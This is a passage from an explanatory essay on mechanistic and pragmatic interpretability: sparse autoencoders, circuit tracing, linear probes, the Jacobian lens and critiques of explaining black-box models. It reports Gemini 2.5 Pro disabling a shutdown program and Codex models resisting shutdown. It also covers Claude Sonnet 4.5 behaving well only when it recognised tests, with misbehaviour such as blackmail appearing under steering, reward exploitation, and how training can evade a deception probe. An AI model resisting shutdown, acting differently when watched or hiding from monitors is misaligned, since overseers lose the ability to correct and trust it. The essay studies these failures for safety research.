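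Networks can also compute with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 inputs. When inputs were rarely active, the network handled more than 40 of them, and every neuron took part in several calculations. Based on this result, they suggested that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which each neuron has a single meaning. If so, interpretability researchers would have to recover the larger network.

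These results show that superposition can happen and when it helps a network, but not how much of it a chatbot has. The researchers chose the features themselves and made them rare, and they suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their toy networks. A chatbot's features are unknown, and they surely vary in importance and tend to occur together in complicated ways. But language does have a great many rare features. For example, a mildly well-known person may appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, yet some models can still answer questions about people like this.

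### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Developers could try to train models without superposition. A penalty on activations prevented it in the toy networks, but they then performed worse, since superposition lets a small network perform like a larger one. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to work out afterwards which directions it uses.

Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. They then train a second, small network on these recordings. Its first half, the encoder, has a long list of candidate features, often many times longer than the list of activations. For each one it computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold, which gives the feature's strength. The second half, the decoder, has an arrow for each feature.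 It multiplies each arrow by the feature's strength and adds the results to rebuild the original activations. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

(squared distance between the activations and the rebuilt version) + *λ* × (sum of the feature strengths).

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards explanations that use few features. The number *λ* sets the balance between them. Some versions count the active features instead of adding up their strengths. The arrows have a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the arrows long and the strengths tiny.

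The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the recorded activations are (0.5, 0.87), the sum of arrows 1 and 2. Strengths of 1, 1, 0 rebuild them exactly, but so do 2, 2, 1 and 3, 3, 2, because the three arrows add up to zero. With *λ* = 0.1, the penalties are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the first set, with only two active features, has the lowest total of the three. Strengths of 0.9, 0.9, 0 reduce the total slightly further, to 0.19. The rebuilt version is then 10% too short, which adds an error of 0.01, but the penalty falls to 0.18. An SAE with this kind of penalty therefore tends to underestimate how strongly features are active.

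After training, a person or another language model looks at the passages that activate each feature and names the feature. Many features respond to something recognisable, which neurons in language models rarely do.

The objective has no term for meaning, however, and the same small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together, and the SAE has room for a fourth arrow that points at their sum. One feature with a strength of 0.95 then explains the activations with a loss of 0.0975, about half the loss with the two true features. Training will favour the combined feature even though the original network stored the two separately. A larger list has more room for such special cases.

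Researchers call one version of this problem feature splitting. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for a feature for saying the word "during" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and they became narrower as the list of features grew. In a related failure, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. The general feature might then respond to American cities except New York and Los Angeles. An auditor who relied on its name would think it covered every American city.

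The features may also change from one SAE training run to the next. Training starts from random weights, and when several lists of features fit the activations about equally well, two runs can produce different ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find a single, definitive list of a model's features. Researchers have also found plausible-looking features when they trained SAEs on networks with random weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using SAEs on a practical task.

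### From features to a replacement model

Even a perfect list of features doesn't show how they work together. To show that, Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it learns to reproduce what a layer's neurons would output in response to them, so it can take the neurons' place. In the team's version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.

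The team replaced all of a model's neurons with such features and left the attention heads as they were. They first tried this on an 18-layer test model. Their largest replacement had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts, which were fairly hard because the team had left out those on which the original was more than 80% confident. Still, a replacement that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for claims about the original.

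To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the replacement. They use the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. They also add an error term to make up any difference between the features' output and the neurons' output. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

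Because the attention patterns are fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts. An earlier feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5. A program draws these contributions as lines in an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. The full graph can have millions of lines even for a short prompt, so the program removes the less influential parts. It typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

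### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The team's clearest example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95. The graph starts with features for each number. Some respond to the exact number, some to its last digit and some to its rough size.

The calculation then follows parallel paths. On one path, features that respond to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activate features for "the sum ends in 5". On another, features for numbers around 30 and around 59 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. A third path works at a precision between these two. Near the end, the features for rough size and last digit together activate features for a sum ending in 95, which raise the probability of the correct answer. Nothing in the graph matches the procedure children learn, in which they add the last digits and carry the one.

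The "6 plus 9" features do the work of an entry in an addition table, and simple algebra shows why the model needs a step of this kind. A feature applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so its input before the threshold is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Call this total *s*. Then

*s*(1, 4) + *s*(2, 3) = *s*(1, 3) + *s*(2, 4),

because both sides add up the same four amounts. Suppose a feature is to be active whenever two numbers add up to 5. Both terms on the left must then be positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the feature will also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect a sum in a single step from the separate numbers.

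The graph describes the corrected replacement, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. They took one group of features at a time, set each feature to the negative of its original value, and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer. When they did this to the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened, including the features for "6 plus 9" and "the sum ends in 5". The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the correct first digit but the last digit of 9 + 9.

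That last detail suggests that the model had used the 9 twice. If so, suppressing "ends in 9" should produce an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The team therefore warned against reading much into the exact digits. The experiment does support the broader claim that separate paths carry the last digit and the rough size, especially since suppressing the rough-size features weakened the path for size but did not affect the last digit.

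Addition is an unusually favourable case because the team could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. Earlier, they had labelled features by looking at ordinary text and made many mistakes. For example, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". A feature for harmful requests cannot be checked by running every case, because nobody can write out every possible harmful request.

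### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on a range of behaviours in Haiku and reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure is a rough guide to how often experts find the method helpful, not to how much of the model they understand.

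The biggest omission is attention. The graph shows what information attention heads move between tokens but not why they move it. For example, if a passage mentions Aunt Sally, Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier but leaves out the interesting step, which is how the model found the word that followed the first "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model picked out 1945.

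The error terms hide other steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was error, so they could not trace what had led to the refusal. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because the features are learned from ordinary text and are least complete on the strange inputs that an attacker would use.

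A graph also shows only active features, although a behaviour may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, a researcher has to ask why the "unable to answer" features were inactive. The team found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictional "Michael Batkin". They had to suspect the circuit existed before they could look for it, but a complete account is supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

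Even the visible part of a graph may describe the replacement model rather than the original. The team made the same changes to activations in both models and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. The replacement can also simplify too much. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version merged these steps into one. The merged graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model does work back and forth in this way.

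Each graph covers one prompt. In principle, researchers could use the fixed connections between features to describe what the model does on all prompts, but superposition again makes this difficult. When millions of features share the same residual stream, nearly every pair has some connection, even pairs that are never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections a central obstacle to a general account, and say that Anthropic's team turned to single prompts mainly to avoid them. Anyone can now draw attribution graphs for popular open-weight models with the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

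### Smaller models and stricter tests

Gao sees circuit tracing as a branch of the ambitious programme, one that gives up some rigour to work on large commercial models. His own group instead gives up scale for more rigour, training new, small models in which most connections are absent so that the circuits are simple.

Gao measures progress against a well-known study from 2022, which traced how a small language model works out who received something in a sentence with two names. The circuit in that study included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the neurons. Gao says that his group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often understand the result fully in a day. To check a circuit, the group replaces everything outside it with average values from all the training data and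 confirms that the behaviour survives. The 2022 study took its averages only from sentences of the same kind, which is an easier test. Gao admits that the comparison is harder because his group built its models to be readable, while the earlier team explained an existing one. He guesses that the method will extend to existing models.

He also argues that the field can measure its progress without first settling what full understanding means. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanations predict and see how much worse the model performs. On the strictest tests of this kind that he knows of, every existing method scores exactly zero. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room for improvement. He blames the lack of progress partly on incentives, since stricter tests make a researcher's results look less impressive. A sceptic could reply that these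 scores are no evidence that the goal is within reach.

One commenter on the essay doubted that the goal makes sense, because a model absorbs much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question would not help, the commenter argued, because the answer is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. This is a practical worry, since networks do contain parts that work against each other and parts that make up for the loss of others. The commenter also saw no clear reason to call the programme ambitious if its supporters settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those of other methods. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but defends the work as a bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded. He thinks a fully explained GPT-1, the small language model that OpenAI released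 in 2018, would teach researchers a great deal about how to explain GPT-2.

Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might end up with a sound explanation for each small region of possible inputs but none for the whole network. Circuit tracing already works this way, producing a new graph for every prompt. These local explanations could still support a guarantee if the regions together covered every input that matters. But a fault that appears only on inputs nobody thought to try would lie in an unexplained region.

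## The view that partial insight is enough if it proves useful

Pragmatists in interpretability accept that most of a network may stay unexplained. They care whether the part they understand helps with a specific problem, such as catching a chatbot that behaves well only during tests. The best-known group works at Google DeepMind under Neel Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thought by 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". His team gave its reasons that year in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

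### Choosing a problem before a method

The team had spent years on complete reverse-engineering and was disappointed with the results, including its own. Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, and nothing suggested the error would disappear. Networks also tend to compensate for a lost part, which made tests of what that part did harder to interpret. Chatbots had also begun to write long chains of reasoning and use outside software, so one answer could depend on many passes through the network with random choices in between.

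Nanda's team suspects that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. Interpretability research has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the rest, which the team is willing to leave unexplained.

This approach starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future systems and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable task on a present-day model that would show progress towards that goal. Researchers then try the easiest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent a technique only if those fail. They may explore out of curiosity for about two weeks at a time, but then they need a task that tests what they found.

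In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer after being told that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found a simpler explanation: it could not both finish the problems and comply, and it sometimes put the problems first. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. They did all this without examining the model's activations. The explanation may not extend to other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

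### Linear probes and the test that SAEs failed

The cheapest tool that does look inside is the linear probe. It takes the list of activations *h* at one place in the network and computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. A toy probe for harmful requests might have *w* = (1, −1, 2) and *b* = −3. For a prompt with activations (2, −1, 0.5), the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 1, and the probability is 0.73. For a prompt with activations (0.5, 1, 0.5), the sum is −2.5 and the probability is 0.08. Researchers set *w* and *b* by training the probe on labelled examples, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

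In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, used this task to test whether SAEs were worth the field's effort. They reasoned that a probe built from a few SAE features would pick up the important concepts and ignore accidental patterns, so it should do better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chatbot from Google, and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but only asked, for example, how many words it had. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

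The score was the chance that a random harmful prompt would rank above a random harmless one. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where SAEs were supposed to have the advantage. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it was given the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information.

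SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. When the team inspected the best features, they found one for question marks, and then saw that only the harmless examples contained questions. Any probe trained on that data could have scored well by detecting questions instead of harm. The team corrected the data before the comparison, so the ordinary probe's near-perfect score is partly due to the SAE.

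The experiment doesn't show why SAEs lost. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or the SAEs may have learned those concepts badly. Smith and colleagues would not have changed course over this result alone, but other groups were finding much the same. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on many kinds of datasets and found that simple methods did better on average and could also be used to find flaws in the data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising gains kept disappearing once the researchers compared SAEs with a strong alternative. Later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may be harder or easier for SAEs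 than a chatbot's activations, but a vague concept can't explain this failure.

Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research but still recommends SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for. When researchers know what they want to detect, it recommends collecting examples and training a probe.

A probe still detects only what it learned from its examples. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector might catch a model whose reasoning openly mentions lying but miss one that deceives strategically. If the test examples contain only open lying, the detector will still get an excellent score. Probes are also limited to questions that someone has already asked.

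### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 Anthropic paper by Gurnee and colleagues, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text, and it needs no labelled examples.

The method begins with a very small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that token and at later ones. A table called the Jacobian records how much each number in the final stream moves for each number changed in the earlier one. In a single prompt this table reflects whatever the model happens to be doing with a concept, so the team averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

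*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final,*t*′ / ∂*h*ℓ,*t*, for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

To read an activation, a program multiplies it by this average table, rescales the result, and applies the matrix *W*ᵤ, which the model itself uses to turn the final stream into a score for every token:

lens(*h*ℓ) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ℓ*h*ℓ)).

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and researchers look at the words at the top of the list.

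Suppose a stream has only two numbers, which in the final layer are the scores for "nine" and "seven", in that order. A middle layer contains (3, 0). An older method, the logit lens, applies the final matrix directly to that layer and would rank "nine" first. But suppose that raising the middle layer's first number by 1 raises the final score for "nine" by 0.1 and for "seven" by 0.8 on average. The J-lens then gives 0.3 for "nine" and 2.4 for "seven", because it accounts for how later layers re-encode information.

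In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens listed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, it listed only the rest of the word. Neither number appeared in the model's output.

To test whether such readings affect the model's answers, the team changed them. They asked Sonnet to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the J-lens direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, Sonnet answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

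In a stricter test, the team used concept directions it had found without the J-lens, by recording activations as the model prepared to talk about each concept. It split each direction into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. Swapping the first part worked 59% of the time, though that part held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping the remainder at equal strength worked 5% of the time. The team calls the readable part the J-space, and it made up at most 10% of the variation in activations in any layer.

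The J-lens leaves out most of what a network represents, though the omitted part seems to matter less for some tasks than for others. When researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, Sonnet identified a Spanish passage as French but continued it in Spanish. Anthropic reports that without its J-space, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but lost more complex reasoning. An auditor reading the J-space might therefore miss habitual behavior even when able to detect a plan.

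Anthropic also published outside reviews, including one by Nanda, in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda's group had repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight Chinese model, and he was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the J-lens partly reveals. The group's results were weaker than the original ones. Swaps changed Qwen's reported choices only slightly, and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes by his group or because Qwen is less capable. In questions that required two facts, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen identified "France" first or produced "Paris"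 directly.

Nanda expects the J-lens to produce false positives as well as omissions. The basic version can only name concepts that fit into one token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Still, it can suggest ideas that an investigator would have missed. When Sonnet received fabricated search results, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", and Nanda said he would not have thought of a planted instruction on first reading. He considers the tool good for suggesting explanations but weaker for confirming them. It also needs little data, since ten prompts give nearly as good a lens as a thousand.

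### Putting activations into words

An investigator who has only a list of words must guess how they fit together. "Reward", for example, might refer to a prize in a story or to the model's own training. Several newer methods produce sentences instead. Barez and colleagues describe one group of methods that uses the language model to explain its own intermediate activations. They also describe LatentQA, which trains a model to put activations into words.

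Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are related to SAEs, but they rebuild an activation from a passage of text instead of a short list of features. If the text allows a good reconstruction, it must carry information about the activation. But it could also include an invented detail that does little harm to the reconstruction, and a reader would have no easy way to tell that detail from the rest.

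*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the part of an NLA that writes the text can make up the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that nobody can trace a statement back to the piece of the activation that prompted it. A linear probe's output is easier to trace, since the probe's weights show exactly how much each activation contributed.

One way to test an NLA is to compare it with another tool. Gurnee and colleagues found that NLAs and the J-lens tended to agree about when a model had recognised a test. In a commentary, Nanda counts this as some support for both tools, but weaker support than it might be, because both depend on how the model represents words and could share errors. The team also gave the tools to an automated auditor. The J-lens did moderately better than SAEs and about as well as NLAs in some cases, but much worse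 on others, including models that exploited flaws in their reward. Nanda doubts that all the answers used for marking were correct, because they relied on NLAs.

### What the tools add before a release

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend. The rate of such behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, and it then chose the most ethical action.

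Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to make the model act as if it were in real use by using steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. The best one came from the difference between a single pair of prompts. Subtracting it reduced the model's awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than this simple difference.

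The 8% misbehaviour rate with steering showed that the 0% rate without it could not be relied on. But the 8% is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in ordinary use, because the tests were contrived and the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of them. The steering vector might also have contained something related to bad behaviour, in which case the researchers would have caused some of the misbehaviour they measured. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened here but thinks it is important to check. Some other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the result depended on which vector the team used.

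The J-lens gives auditors another way to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space when the model had not written them. Removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour. Nanda is more cautious about the removal than about the reading, since a model that can't write "fictional" may write something quite different for that reason alone. If the J-lens detected suspicion during a test, he would become moderately more confident that the model had recognised the test. That would justify running another test but would not be enough to clear the model for release.

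Developers also find useful evidence without these tools. Nanda's team searched transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro and found some awareness of being tested and some odd expressions of frustration, including "My trust in reality is fading". The model's safety report briefly discussed the results.

### Using the inside of a model to train it

If researchers can find an unwanted concept in a model, they can try to keep training from reinforcing it. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom Nanda's team supervised, did this by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. Every example in their training data contained a misleading cue, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. Without any change to the training examples, the method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples of bad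 behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a less direct method. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the training had not included those cases. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. Nanda liked the experiment but noted that many theories of how language models work could have inspired it.

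A more direct approach would be to include a probe's output in the reward, lowering it when the probe detects deception. Suppose the toy probe above detects deception instead of harmful requests, and gives a probability of 0.73 for a prompt with activations (2, −1, 0.5). Training could lower this to 0.12 by moving only the first activation from 2 to −1. The model might have stopped deceiving, or it might now carry the same information in a direction that the probe does not measure. The reward would be equally high in both cases, and the developer could no longer rely on the probe to detect deception. Google DeepMind warns that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it too hard, which is known as Goodhart's law. A second probe kept out of training would offer some protection, though it could also fail if it relied on the same activations.

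Removing a concept during training carries less of this risk, because the model isn't rewarded for appearing to lack it. But the model may still learn to represent the concept in another way.

### The case for completeness, and the reply

Leo Gao's worry about models that hide their aims applies to all these tools. Even if every reading from the J-space were correct, an auditor could not conclude that the rest of the network was harmless.

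Other critics worry about the effect on the science. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended curiosity on much the same grounds as David Bau, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their work. Much of AI safety seemed to this commenter to have given up on understanding intelligence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to making interpretability compete with simple methods. Interpretability takes more work than prompting, so if both are judged by the same score, interpretability work may survive because it scored well rather than because it explained the model.

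Google DeepMind's favourite example partly supports these critics. Lindsey's work on Sonnet began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. He finds measurable tasks helpful at the end of a project but not during it. Google DeepMind replies that his team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make. Most researchers have neither, so they need more protection against wasting months on an attractive idea.

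Google DeepMind answers "Maybe?" when asked whether it is just giving up. It concedes that it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering, which it says safety does not require. It still wants some researchers to pursue that ambitious programme and would welcome any complex method that worked on a real task. Tasks can test understanding as well as control. For example, researchers can predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, or try to find a goal that others have hidden in a model. Another commenter defended the approach more broadly, arguing that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from partial improvements.

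This reply is convincing where a partial finding changes a decision. Anthropic learned that Sonnet's 0% was misleading, and Smith and colleagues built an excellent detector for harmful requests, both without a full account of the model involved. The reply is weaker where someone wants assurance that a model has no hidden fault. Pragmatists then have to combine several imperfect tools and hope that they fail in different places. It is hard to establish that they do. Nanda, for example, worries that NLAs and the J-lens share errors.

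## The view that explanations of opaque models cannot carry trust

Pragmatists judge a partial explanation by whether it helps with a task. Some critics think this is too low a standard for decisions about bail, medical treatment or the release of a powerful AI system, because an explanation that usually helps may mislead in the case that matters. Cynthia Rudin, Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio have such doubts for different reasons and recommend different alternatives.

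### Why Rudin would stop explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to a common practice in explainable AI. Engineers take a model that nobody can follow, fit a simpler model to imitate its predictions, and offer the simpler model as an explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that "Explanations must be wrong." If the simpler model matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. The explanation therefore differs from the original somewhere, and there it is false. If the two agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the people who receive an explanation get a wrong one, and they can't tell that it is wrong.

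A bank could partly meet this objection by running both models on the baker's loan application and withholding the explanation if they disagreed. But two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a weighted sum to COMPAS's results, found that race carried weight even when age and criminal history were included, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion was unjustified, because COMPAS doesn't seem to be a weighted sum and race is correlated with age and criminal history in the records. A weighted sum can't fit a curved relationship between age and the score, so race could have gained weight by compensating for that error. Her point concerns only what COMPAS computes, and a score that ignores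 race can still treat one group worse than another.

She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and for high-stakes decisions she wants models that people can read from the start. For the task COMPAS performs, an algorithm called CORELS produced this one from past records:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest;
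- otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules).

If *λ* is 0.01 and three rules get 34% of cases wrong, adding a fourth that lowers the error to 33.5% would raise the total from 0.37 to 0.375, so the algorithm leaves it out. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

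A short model also leaves less room for human error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A judge who reads the rules can also see that they leave out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS does too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

COMPAS, however, is a better example of secrecy than of complexity. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The task also suits her remedy, because its inputs are few and have plain meanings. For data like these, she calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes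 in the data. Rudin accepts that readability is much harder to define for data without labelled columns, such as photographs and text, but she believes that image models can be made partly readable without losing accuracy.

Her proposed law takes account of this by barring organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Either rule might change how a bank decides on the baker's loan, but neither would stop a company from selling a chatbot, since nobody has built a readable model that does the same job.

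Rudin also concedes that explanations have some use. Zech and colleagues found that a network for reading x-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. An explanation too unreliable to justify a diagnosis may therefore still reveal a fault in the model.

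### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, starts from the nature of complex systems. In a complex system, a huge number of parts affect one another through many weak connections, and patterns appear in the whole that none of the parts shows alone. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott think that neural networks are complex systems too, and that their complexity is what makes them powerful.

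Their main argument is that an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, cannot be compressed into an explanation that a person can hold in mind, which is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. A summary can describe the general pattern, but it has to leave out rare cases for which no simple rule works, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

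This argument is strong against a one-paragraph account of a whole model, but weaker against a long account that people consult one part at a time. Much of a model's size may also come from the facts it stores, and a short description of how it looks up a fact doesn't have to list them all. The rare cases are a more serious difficulty, because an auditor doesn't know in advance which part of the account to consult.

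Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. In 2021 researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of texts. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task, but the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

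That verdict is harsher than some of the evidence supports. The newsletter version of the essay said that Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability. The website version says this only of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which is closer to what the team had announced. The essay appeared in May 2025, before Anthropic used a steering vector to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test result was misleading.

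The essay recommends studying larger patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks helped develop. One example is a steering vector for honesty. The essay notes that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, so the organisation of the whole may matter more than any single part. But a vector labelled "honesty" is also an explanation of an opaque model, and its label may be as mistaken as the label on a neuron.

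Rudin thinks researchers give up too easily on readable models that could compete with opaque ones, while Hendrycks and Hiscott treat opacity as one of the drawbacks that come with capability. Both sides may be right about the cases they know best. A model with three rules can match COMPAS at predicting rearrest, but a task like translating a novel presumably needs a much more complex model.

### Bengio's doubt

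Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, made his remark at a talk organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2024, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. His remark, translated from Xataka's Spanish, was that he personally did not believe we would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although we could get some interesting clues. He placed his hope in breaking down the process by which an AI reaches its answers into parts that people can interpret.

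Xataka does not say what the fundamental reasons are, so the remark is best read as an expert's forecast. Bengio doubts only that anyone will decode the networks themselves. A system could still be understandable if it reached its answers through steps that people can check, even if an unreadable network carried out each step. He hasn't dismissed the research either, since Barez and colleagues list him among the five senior advisers to their survey of mechanistic interpretability.

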